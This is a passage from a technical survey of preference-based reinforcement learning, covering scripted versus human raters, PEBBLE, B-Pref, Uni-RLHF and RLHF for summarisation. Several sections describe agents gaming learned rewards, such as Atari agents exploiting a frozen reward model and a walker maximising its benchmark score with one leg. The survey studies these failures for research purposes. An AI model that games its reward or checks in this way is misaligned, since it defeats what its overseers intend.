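Jia and colleagues left open how the amount of data a learner needs grows with run length when it sees only total rewards. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answered this for step rewards between 0 and 1. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the learner needs a number of runs proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the run length, apart from logarithmic factors and the coverage coefficient. They prove that this many runs are enough and that no algorithm can succeed with fewer in the worst case. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the run length therefore multiplies the requirement by 16 instead of 8.

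These figures count runs, not labels. A run with a reward for every step has $H$ labels, so $H^3$ such runs contain $H^4$ labels, the same order as with one label per run. Labeling whole runs therefore takes a similar number of human judgments but more runs, and someone who has to watch each run to the end may still spend more time.

Ren and Xie obtain the same leading dependence on $H$ for preferences, multiplied by constants that depend on the response model and the range of possible returns. That range grows with $H$, so the comparison with numerical totals is fair only if these constants stay moderate as runs get longer.

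The result can change sharply if the outcome is not a sum. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a run succeeds only if every step does, such as a proof that fails if one line is wrong. Almost every run fails, and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. The number of labelled runs needed can therefore grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even with predictable transitions and good coverage of every single step. For 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 labelled runs to bring the expected shortfall in the success rate below one eighth. They also identify non-additive outcomes for which the requirement stays polynomial, provided that different step rewards lead to clearly different outcomes.

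Short clips would help a great deal in such a task. If coin tosses choose the actions, about one in a million 20-step runs has no wrong action, compared with about one in 32 five-step clips. But the rater would have to tell from the clip alone that none of its actions was wrong.

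## Scripted teachers as the standard test, 2021 to 2026

The proofs by Zhan, Jia and their colleagues assume that a formula generates the rater's answers. From 2021, the standard experiments made the same assumption. Christiano and colleagues had used both a scripted teacher and human contractors in 2017, but researchers comparing algorithms now usually used only a scripted teacher.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for using scripted teachers in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods. Testing many algorithms with people is too slow, and a person's reward function is inaccessible, so it can't be used to score the agent exactly. A rough calculation supports the first reason. One B-Pref run on a robot-arm task can use 20,000 answers. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that contractors needed in 2017, a person would take 17 to 28 hours to give them, and ten repeats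 would take 170 to 280 hours. A scripted teacher answers at once and applies the same rule in every repeat.

### PEBBLE: explore first, then relabel

Many of these tests build on *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm designed to get more from each answer by changing what the agent does before and between queries.

In the 2017 robot experiments, a quarter of the queries showed an agent moving at random. Such clips are hard to judge and all look much alike. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps of exploration without a rater, during which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

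$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states visited so far. A state at distance 0.1 from that neighbour gets a reward of $-2.3$, and one at distance 2 gets 0.7. The program also rescales these values. By the first query, the robot has a variety of movements to show.

The program then sends its queries in sessions. With the largest budget for Walker, a two-legged robot, it sends 140 pairs of clips every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. It chooses the pairs for which the reward model's predicted probability that one clip is preferred is closest to 0.5. This criterion can favour a pair for which several models all predict 0.5, which the 2017 criterion would pass over because it selects pairs on which the models disagree. Both criteria beat random selection on Quadruped, a four-legged robot,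 but made little difference on easier tasks.

The last change is to reuse old experience with updated rewards. The policy algorithms of 2017 learned from the agent's latest steps and then discarded them. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step in a *replay buffer* and learns from it many times. Each step is stored with the reward that the model predicted at the time, which may be out of date. Suppose an early reward model gives 0.8 to a robot lying on its back and waving its legs, and after the next session the model gives the same step $-0.5$. The agent would still learn to lie down from the old reward. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. On Quadruped, this relabelling greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further.

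The budgets varied widely between tasks. The last column applies the answering speed of 2017:

| Tasks | Answers per run | Steps per clip | Time for a human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three walking and running robots | 400 to 1,400 | 50 | 20 minutes to 2 hours |
| Four robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button | 2,500 to 10,000 | 10 | 2 to 14 hours |
| Two harder arm tasks, Sweep Into and Drawer Open | 25,000 or 50,000 | 10 | 21 to 69 hours |

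With 1,400 scripted answers, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the task reward in all three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer policy algorithm, PPO, but even with 2,100 answers it fell short of PPO trained on the task reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on the arm tasks, but the largest numbers of answers used there would be impractical for a person to give.

The researchers also acted as raters themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. They used 50 answers to teach Hopper a backflip, compared with 900 in 2017, and 200 to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg.

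### Six teachers and one query

PEBBLE's scripted teacher never made a mistake. B-Pref, by the same three researchers and Anca Dragan, followed within months and added five imperfect teachers. All six come from one formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta S(A)}}{e^{\beta S(A)}+e^{\beta S(B)}},\qquad S(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

The score $S$ of a clip with $H$ steps is a weighted sum of its task rewards $r_t$. With $\beta=0$ the teacher answers at random, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ it always picks the clip with the higher score. The weight is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step back from the end of the clip, so a value below 1 makes earlier steps count for less, as if the rater mainly remembered how the clip ended.

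The program first discards the query if both clips have partial returns below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$. It then records a tie if the two partial returns differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$. Otherwise, it draws an answer from the formula and reverses it with probability $\epsilon$. Because tasks have different reward scales, each threshold, when in use, is 10% of the current policy's average return over a clip of the same length.

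Suppose clips $A$ and $B$ each have five steps and earn points in only one of them: $A$ earns 1 point in its first step, and $B$ earns 0.8 points in its last. The agent currently averages 3 points per step, or 15 per clip, so each threshold is 1.5.

| Teacher | Change from a perfect rater | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | $A$, because 1 is more than 0.8 |
| Stoc (random) | $\beta=1$ | $A$ with probability 0.55 |
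| Myopic (short-sighted) | $\gamma=0.9$ | $B$, because $A$'s point now counts as 0.66 |
| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $A$ with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}>0$ | None, because both clips earn less than 1.5 |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}>0$ | Tie, because the gap of 0.2 is less than 1.5 |

If the agent averaged only 1 point per step, the thresholds would be 0.5. Skip would then pick $A$, and Equal would still call a tie. (The appendix gives the Mistake teacher an $\epsilon$ of 0, evidently a misprint for the 0.1 in the main text.)

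Unlike the thresholds, $\beta$ stays at 1 in every task. If all rewards in the example were ten times larger, Stoc would pick $A$ with probability 0.88 instead of 0.55. The same $\beta$ can therefore simulate a careless rater in one task and a careful one in another.

### What each departure cost

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method on Walker, Quadruped and two arm tasks. They gave both methods the exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries. They scored the two walking robots by dividing the agent's return by the return of an agent trained on the task reward, and the arms by success rate. Each result summarises ten runs.

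Wrong answers hurt performance most. Both algorithms often performed poorly with Stoc and Mistake but did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal. On Quadruped, Skip and Equal led to better results than Oracle. Equal may have helped because Oracle has to choose between clips even when they earn, say, 10 and 10.1, and the reward model then has to fit a difference that hardly matters. Lee and colleagues plot these effects but give no numbers in the text, and they don't mention Myopic when discussing the results.

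The Stoc teacher follows exactly the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, much as the 2012 rater matched its learner. The damage must therefore come from answers that contain little information, rather than from a wrong model of the rater. In the example, Stoc's answer provides less than a hundredth of a bit about which clip earned more, compared with about half a bit from Mistake's.

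Lee and colleagues also tried to apply Christiano and colleagues' remedy for wrong labels. They softened each label from 1 to 0.95 or from 0 to 0.05, which hardly helped with the Mistake teacher on Walker. But Christiano and colleagues describe adjusting the model's predicted probability, which is not equivalent, so the test is only weak evidence about their 2017 formula. If the model favours the right clip by 5 points and the teacher picks the other one, the 2017 formula reduces that answer's effect on the reward model to about 11% of its original size, whereas softening the label reduces it to about 95%.

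### One function rates and scores

In these experiments, the task reward determines the scripted teacher's answers and usually also the learner's final score. A normalised return of 1 shows that the learner recovered enough of the reward to do as well as an agent trained on it, but not that the reward described good behaviour.

In one of PEBBLE's own trials, for example, an agent trained on Walker's task reward learned to walk on one leg and got the maximum score. A scripted teacher that uses this reward would not mark the agent down for using one leg, and the benchmark would record a complete success. The researchers wanted a two-legged walk, and used 200 answers of their own to teach the robot to walk that way. The resulting agent could at best have matched the one-legged walker's benchmark score.

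The choice of tasks also favours the scripted teacher. B-Pref uses only dense rewards, which give the agent feedback throughout a run, and leaves sparse rewards to future work. In a dense task, even a short clip of mediocre behaviour has an informative partial return. In Enduro, where only overtaking earned points, feedback from the 2017 contractors worked better than the scripted teacher's. Scripted teachers thus work best where someone has already written a helpful reward, but preference learning is meant to remove the need for one.

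Scripted teachers also made tuning easy because no human had to answer the queries, as in the 2016 study by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann. Lee and colleagues tuned all settings separately for each task. For the rebuilt 2017 method on the arm tasks, they chose from four intervals between feedback sessions and five session sizes.

### Errors that depend on what the clips show

The Mistake teacher reverses one answer in ten, whatever the clips contain, so a learner can average the errors out. If $A$ is better than $B$, nine answers in ten will be correct, and the fitted log-odds of about 2.2 will still favour $A$. Averaging does not help when errors depend on what the raters see, as they did in 2017, when a simulated hand only appeared to grasp its object.

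Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built scripted teachers with errors of this kind. One of them is more likely to reverse its answer when two clips are similar:

$$N(A,B)=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert A-B\rVert^{2}}\right)$$

This teacher is wrong 11% of the time when the distance between the clips is 3, and 44% of the time when it is 1.5. A second teacher's errors depend on how much the clips differ in the size of the joint torques. A third reverses its answer for the pairs to which the learner's own reward model assigns the most similar returns.

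They tested these teachers, with 10% to 40% of the labels reversed, mainly on *RIME* (2024), a version of PEBBLE designed to filter out wrong answers. In some settings, errors that depended on the clips hurt RIME much more than the same number of random errors. Methods without a filter did better than RIME in most settings. On Walker, however, the torque errors were easier to filter than random ones. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the filter's design, which targets random errors. Systematic errors agree with the answers around them, so they don't stand out as random errors do, and the reward model may learn them as preferences.

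The formula for some of these teachers makes them wrong every time two clips are at a distance of 1 or less, whereas a person who can't tell the clips apart would guess and be right half the time. Even so, the results show that an algorithm that does better than others under random errors can lose that advantage when the errors have a pattern.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

Another problem with offline tests is that a policy's good score may not be due to the learned reward model. In these tests, a preference-based method fits a reward model to answers about clips from recorded runs, uses it to label every recorded step, and trains a policy on the labeled steps.

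Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that offline reinforcement learning can produce good policies even from wrong rewards. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by $-1$. Across five algorithms and about 16,000 trained agents, many policies still did well. On Hopper, agents trained on wrong rewards often beat both the policy that had collected the data and a policy that imitated the data, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward.

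The explanation has two parts. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic: they assume the worst about situations that the data don't cover. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\ \text{staying within the data}$$

where $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the wrong reward $\tilde r$. They call the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". The other part is a bias in the recordings. A Hopper run stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what comes after a fall, and a pessimistic agent learns to avoid falling. In several of the Hopper datasets, longer runs also have higher returns. An agent that only tries to keep going therefore does well, even if its reward counts every bit of progress as a loss.

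Differences in the length of recorded runs therefore reveal part of the goal, as did the early endings that Christiano and colleagues removed from their tasks in 2017.

The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. All HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps, and the wrong rewards usually did no better there than imitation. Learning from the Hopper and Walker datasets that mix the behaviour of many policies also required a good reward, because those datasets contained many ways to keep a run going, not all of them good.

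*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reports that giving every step a reward of zero, or the average reward, was competitive with using the true reward on many tasks from D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports the same result and identifies tasks that do need a reward. One is a maze in which the agent travels to randomly placed goals, where a zero or constant reward made performance much worse.

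Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as a control, and propose a measure of how far the data alone determine the result:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^{*}}{\max\{J^{*}-J_{\text{worst}},\,0\}}$$

Here $J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest return that the algorithm gets from the three wrong rewards. Suppose $J^{*}$ is 100 and a preference-based method reaches 85. If $J_{\text{worst}}$ is 80, the bias is 5 and the rater's answers may have contributed very little. If $J_{\text{worst}}$ is 20, the bias is 1.25 and the method must have learned a good deal from the answers.

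### Scripted teachers in 2026

Scripted teachers remain the default. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take their labels from the task reward and describe this as common practice. Their method starts with only ten labelled pairs and extends the labels to thousands more pairs by matching videos of the clips. They tested it on D4RL locomotion data and Meta-World, both benchmarks where Li and colleagues had found the survival instinct. Comparison with an agent trained on a reward of zero is especially important when there are so few labels.

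Other researchers have adapted the teachers to simulate new kinds of feedback and raters. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, simulate ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Early in training, when most runs are poor, they divide the poor runs into several narrow classes, then merge those classes once better runs appear, to imitate how people adjust their standards as they see more runs. They also ran a study with human participants. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, model a population of users with different preferences instead of a single rater, and add varying amounts of label noise.

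B-Pref's practice of testing several kinds of rater error has spread to feedback other than comparisons. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) simulates people labelling what a robot is doing. It tested several kinds of error in those labels, and each lowered performance. These papers use more varied raters than PEBBLE did, and some add human trials, but most of the evidence still comes from answers computed from a known reward.

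### The case for controlled errors

The strongest argument for scripted teachers is that they separate causes that are mixed together in human data. Christiano and colleagues could not tell how much the contractors' mistakes, differing standards and uneven working hours had each affected the Atari results. B-Pref changes one property of the teacher at a time, so any consistent difference from Oracle must come from that property.

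The benchmark also provides some evidence about uneven working hours. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of queries fixed but doubled or halved the number in the early sessions. This made little difference in most tasks, which suggests that moderately uneven timing does little harm by itself. A human study could hardly have isolated the effect of timing, because the raters' moods and mistakes, and perhaps the raters themselves, would also have varied between sessions.

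Lee and colleagues accept that their teachers may all differ from real people, and note that benchmark users can combine several departures in one teacher. The loss from a combination may differ from the sum of the separate losses. For example, a short-sighted rater who also skips poor clips gives the learner fewer answers, and those answers depend mostly on how the clips end. The size of each departure is also a choice, and B-Pref's 10% error rate was not measured from human raters. Replacing it with measured rates for different kinds of clips would keep the experimental control while making the results more relevant to people.

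## Tests with real and non-expert raters, 2018 to 2026

Researchers have to hire people and compare the results to find out how real raters differ from a scripted teacher, but they often don't. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review covering 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.

### Contractors and a scripted teacher on nine games

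*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz and colleagues, was the first large comparison after 2017 and came from the same two laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI. It addressed games in which an agent starting from scratch never reaches anything worth comparing. An expert game tester first played three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate this play, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of 25-step clips, as in 2017, while labelling continued. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress when it learned from comparisons without demonstrations.

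The full budget was 6,800 labels per game, or about nine hours of work at 750 labels an hour. Most experiments used a scripted teacher, but contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning also labelled all nine games. Their labels gave better results than the scripted teacher's only in Beamrider. Results were about equal in most games, and clearly worse with human labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

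In Enduro, human labels no longer had an advantage over scripted ones. The agent trained on scripted labels in 2017 had scored nothing, but Ibarz and colleagues used a different policy algorithm, based on DQN, which scored about 1,600 from scripted labels without any demonstrations. The contractors therefore probably succeeded in 2017 partly because the earlier learner needed their help to get started.

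The comparison was not quite even. Each scripted result comes from three training runs and each human result from one. The scripted teacher also answered after every 100,000 steps of play, whereas the contractors' labels arrived about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. This delay may explain some of the human disadvantage.

### Mistakes or a different goal

An agent trained on human labels may score low because the reward model fits the labels badly or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, but both can also happen with scripted labels. The two causes specific to human raters are pressing the wrong key and wanting something other than a high score.

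Ibarz and colleagues measured the effect of wrong key presses by reversing a share of the scripted teacher's labels. The contractors had answered wrongly 5% to 10% of the time, and reversing that share of the scripted labels did little harm in most games. (The allowance for random answers kept from 2017 amounts to 5% wrong answers, so it was about right.) The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that most pairs of clips earn nothing and tie, which leaves few informative labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

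The researchers compared the learned reward with the game's points over the same stretches of play to check whether the contractors' goals differed from the game's. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors had penalized deaths, which didn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive.

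The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated a favoured movement without getting anywhere, even though it should have given the contractors a large advantage over a scripted teacher in games where points are rare. The loops Knox and colleagues studied trap an agent in the same way.

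Some of the learned reward's departures from the game score were harmless. In Qbert, the contractors' labels didn't distinguish clips in which the agent covered one tile from clips in which it covered two. The learned reward therefore missed small differences in points over 25 steps, but it tracked points well over 1,000 steps.

### When the labelling stops

In another experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its reward from the model kept rising while its game score collapsed.

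The new agent had found behaviour that no rater had judged, as the Pong agent of 2017 did when all its labels came at the start. Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation of this kind while labelling continued. These reward models were apparently trained on scripted labels, since the researchers picked the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. If so, even error-free labels don't prevent such exploitation once labelling stops.

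### A hundred crowd workers

The 2018 contractors worked on one family of games. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels for about 30 tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand, Atari games and simulated driving. They paid about 100 crowd workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. For the walking robots, the workers compared 2,000 pairs of four-second clips per dataset.

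Yuan and colleagues worked hard to make the answers uniform. Every task came with written criteria and five examples the researchers had labelled and explained, and for Atari the workers had to play the game for at least ten minutes. The researchers also mixed in queries they had answered themselves, and discarded labels when accuracy on these was too low. When they noticed common misunderstandings, they rewrote the instructions.

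The researchers tested this procedure on a driving task, a left turn at a crossing, for which they had labelled 300 clips themselves. Some workers saw only the task description, others also saw the five examples, and a third condition added the filter. Agreement with the researchers' labels rose at each step and reached 98%. Part of the last gain is automatic, because the filter removes labels for disagreeing with the researchers.

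### The same labels, six different answers

Yuan and colleagues then trained agents offline, on recorded runs whose rewards they replaced with learned ones. They compared crowd labels with scripted ones for three policy algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two kinds of reward model, an ordinary neural network and a transformer like the one in *Preference Transformer*. The table gives the average score over nine datasets of walking and running robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

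| Policy algorithm | Reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Ordinary network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Ordinary network | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Ordinary network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The crowd labels were the same in every row, but how they compared with a scripted teacher's labels varied. They appear to be as good in the first row and better in the sixth, but in the fifth they appear to lower the agent's score by almost a third. For one Hopper dataset, IQL scored 87 with crowd labels and the ordinary network but 23 with the same labels and the transformer.

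One unusual run can also skew an average over three runs. On the robot-hand tasks, IQL with the ordinary network scored 53.5 with scripted labels and 49.3 with crowd labels. Nearly all of this gap comes from one of the nine datasets, a nail-hammering task on which the scores from crowd labels had a mean of 91 and a standard deviation of 62.

The close match in the first row needs to be checked against agents trained with a reward of zero. Li and colleagues had shown that such offline agents can do well on some of these datasets, and where they do, crowd and scripted labels will lead to similar scores because neither matters much. Yuan and colleagues report no such agents, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

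The driving tasks are more informative. Agents trained on crowd labels completed 71% of their drives, compared with 63% for agents trained on scripted labels and 70% for agents trained on the task reward, which the researchers had refined over several rounds. On the left turn, the success rates were 70% with crowd labels, 52% with scripted labels and 53% with the task reward.

A possible reason is the task reward, which adds points for distance travelled and deducts 40 for a collision. Suppose one car waits at the crossing for five seconds while another drives on at 10 metres a second and then hits the car in front. If distance is counted in metres, the second car gains 50 points and loses 40, so a scripted teacher prefers the crash. Yuan and colleagues told the workers to put avoiding collisions before speed. In a left turn that they show frame by frame, the agent trained on the task reward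 hits a stationary car, while the crowd-trained agent stops and waits.

### Ratings that don't follow the return

Kharyal and colleagues asked people to rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. Their learner, R4, draws one clip from each rating class and ranks the clips by predicted return. Its loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3$, or about 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation to ranking so that it can reduce this loss by gradient descent.

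Eight people took part. Seven rated clips of Reacher, in which an arm should touch a dot, and six rated clips of Hopper. They could choose how many classes to use, add a lower class if they came across a worse clip, and skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 classes, some of which contained a single clip. Because the learner draws from every class at every step, it reuses that single clip each time, so one careless rating can have a large effect.

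The participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same benchmark return. The study's simulated rater does this only when the returns fall on either side of a class boundary. Even so, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones on Reacher, the only task for which Kharyal and colleagues show this comparison. With human ratings, R4 also outperformed an older rating-based method on both tasks, with an average return of 1,410 against 724 on Hopper.

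Their analysis of noisy ratings may explain this. When a clip could receive different ratings, the loss pulls its predicted rank towards their average. The learner therefore still finds the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average, even if individual ratings vary widely. It fails if people consistently rate some kind of good behaviour below a worse kind. The researchers had told participants which behaviours counted as good and bad on each task, which made such reversals less likely. Seven of the eight participants also had a background in computing, including three in reinforcement learning, so the result provides little evidence about non-experts.

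### Five or ten human labels

Errors matter more when there are only a few labels. Luu and colleagues' method starts from ten labelled pairs per simulated task. They used scripted labels except on one dataset of Hopper runs. They explain that scripted labels had remained ineffective on that dataset for every method, even in large quantities, so they used human labels that other researchers had collected. Their agent scored 91 with ten of these human labels, slightly more than the 88 of an agent trained on the task reward.

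They don't explain why the scripted labels failed. One possibility is that a robot lunging forward just before a fall covers as much ground in a short clip as one that hops steadily. A person can see the fall coming, but the partial return doesn't include it. Yuan and colleagues' results on the same dataset only partly support this idea, because crowd labels beat scripted ones with the ordinary network and IQL but did much worse with the transformer.

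Luu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm, with a person answering five queries about lifting a toy banana and ten about opening a drawer. The arm lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten, compared with five of ten on each task when it learned from the labelled pairs alone. With five labels, one wrong answer would be a fifth of the evidence, and the program would copy it to many of the 2,000 unlabelled pairs. However, the queries were probably easy to answer, since half of the recorded attempts had failed and success is usually obvious.

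### Standards that drift

The people in these studies had time to think about each clip. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) instead used scores that 50 people had given in real time while watching agents learn to bowl, find treasure and play hide-and-seek. Each person gave a continuous score between −1 and 1 for five minutes in the bowling game and ten minutes in each of the other two.

Ji and Chen suspected that people's standards change as the agent improves, so that they praise it at first for moving around at all but later see the same wandering as failure. They used an image-recognition network to group similar moments of play and found that one person's scores for similar moments varied widely, except in bowling, where the pattern was less clear. Changing standards could explain this variation, but two moments can also look alike and deserve different scores, and a person who reacts late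 may score the wrong moment.

If a rater scores wandering at 0.4 in the first minute and −0.2 in the ninth, a model trained to predict the scores will predict about 0.1, which matches neither score. Ji and Chen therefore compare scores only within five-second windows, assuming that a rater's standards don't change that fast. Each window contains ten scores, which yield 45 comparisons. Two scores that differ by less than 5% of the range count as a tie. The 45 comparisons contain no more information than the ten scores, and none of them directly compares early play with late play.

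This conversion beat a model trained on the raw scores when the person's feedback was good. To handle poorer feedback, Ji and Chen combine feedback from several people. They train a reward model for each person, use all the models to compare the same pairs of clips, and train a final model on the combined votes. The pooled version remained effective across good and poor raters, and on the harder tasks it outperformed a detailed reward written by experts. The agent trains on this final model without further human feedback, the same condition under which the Atari agents of 2018 learned to exploit their reward.

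Ji and Chen also list fatigue and lapses of attention among the causes of noisy feedback, but their sessions were too short to show much fatigue. Labelling one Atari game in 2018 took about nine hours, but fatigue and raters' standards both change over time, so a rising error rate alone could not have shown which was responsible.

### Whose answer is correct

Calculating an error rate requires a correct answer to compare against, and these studies define it differently. Yuan and colleagues count a label as correct if it matches their own. Ji and Chen treat the combined judgment of many raters as correct. Combining judgments removes one person's mistakes, but if 30 people like fast driving and 20 like cautious driving, it also removes the opinion of the 20.

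The benchmark's score is not a neutral standard either, as PEBBLE's one-legged walker showed. Yuan and colleagues told the workers to mark down a robot that walks on one leg, even if it gets further than the other robot. Some of the workers' apparent errors, when compared with scripted labels, may therefore come from following the instructions.

Training raters raises the same difficulty. Worked examples can teach people how to turn a goal into an answer, for instance whether to count a fall that is about to happen. This could help a learner that assumes raters respond in a particular way, and Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes depending on how researchers train them. But examples can also replace the rater's goal with the researcher's, and 98% agreement would not show which had happened.

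Yuan and colleagues ran one small test without the benchmark. They trained a simulated walker on judgments of several qualities, including how human its movements looked, then had it walk at three levels of human likeness. Five people watched the videos without knowing the settings. All five picked out the most human walk, and four picked out the least human one.

### Breakout, twice

Breakout shows how hard it is to explain the size of the gap between human and scripted labels. In 2018, human labels made the agent clearly worse at the game. In the crowd study, they raised its score from 3 to 34. (On Boxing, Enduro and Pong, crowd and scripted labels gave almost the same scores.)

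The instructions differed. Yuan and colleagues told workers that the clip with more points was better, which is also the scripted teacher's rule. The 2018 contractors had to judge the outcome they could see, and many evidently saw a successful hit. In studies that find a small gap, including that of Kharyal and colleagues, raters tend to be given criteria close to the task reward. These results show that people can apply such criteria well enough to train an agent, but not what people would have preferred without them.

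The agents also had different opportunities to exploit a flawed reward. The 2018 agent played for 50 million steps and had plenty of time to discover that dropping the ball led to an easy hit. The crowd study's agent learned from recorded games, and its algorithm kept it close to the play in those recordings, so it was unlikely to learn a trick that they didn't contain.

The large gap in the crowd study depends as much on the scripted result as on the human one. A score of 3 is very low for an agent that reached 80 when trained on the game's own points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a sum of points misses, but a fault in the training could also produce the gap. Training one agent on labels from workers told to count points, and another on labels from workers told only how the game works, would at least separate the effect of the instructions from that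 of the learner.

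## Language models: whole answers and raters simulated by models, 2019 to 2026

A text summary has no built-in score like the one in Breakout, so researchers who applied preference learning to language models could not compute a rater's answers from a task reward. Instead, they hired people or built models to imitate them. They also went back to comparing whole trajectories, such as complete summaries, because half a summary is hard to judge.

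### One score for a whole summary

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the post plus the summary so far, the action is the next token, and a finished summary is a whole trajectory. Giving the model the same post twice produces two trajectories that start in the same state. Wilson and colleagues needed a resettable simulator to do this in 2012.

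The project followed the usual loop in large batches. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries produced candidates, raters chose between two at a time, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model is a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. It takes the post and the entire summary as input. Its score doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for single steps, as it was in 2017, so it can be lower when one sentence repeats an earlier one.

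The policy algorithm still has to work out which tokens earned the score. The summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, but a chatbot's answer can have hundreds. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO with a second network, the *value function* $V$, which predicts the final score from the text so far. Leaving aside a penalty described below, the learning signal for the token at step $t$ is

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\bigl[V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\bigr]$$

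where the actual score replaces the last prediction. If the predicted score drops from 0.4 to −0.1 when the model adds an invented fact, that drop counts in full against the token that caused it. Earlier tokens share the blame, but less and less. With $\lambda=0.95$, the value in these experiments, a change counts for 36% at a distance of 20 tokens, 9% at 47 and less than 0.01% at 200. In a long answer, the early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the value function's predictions. The improvement that Jia and colleagues proved for labels on whole runs doesn't extend to text.

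Two precautions make the problem easier. The policy starts from the model that already writes acceptable summaries, and the reward includes a penalty for moving away from it:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the starting model. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.23 points for a summary that is 100 times as probable under the current policy as under the starting model. The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the summaries similar to those the raters have judged. Each policy wrote a million practice summaries, and training the largest took about 320 GPU-days.

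In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the preference-trained models' advantage by about 5 points, but raters still preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

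### Teaching raters the researchers' standard

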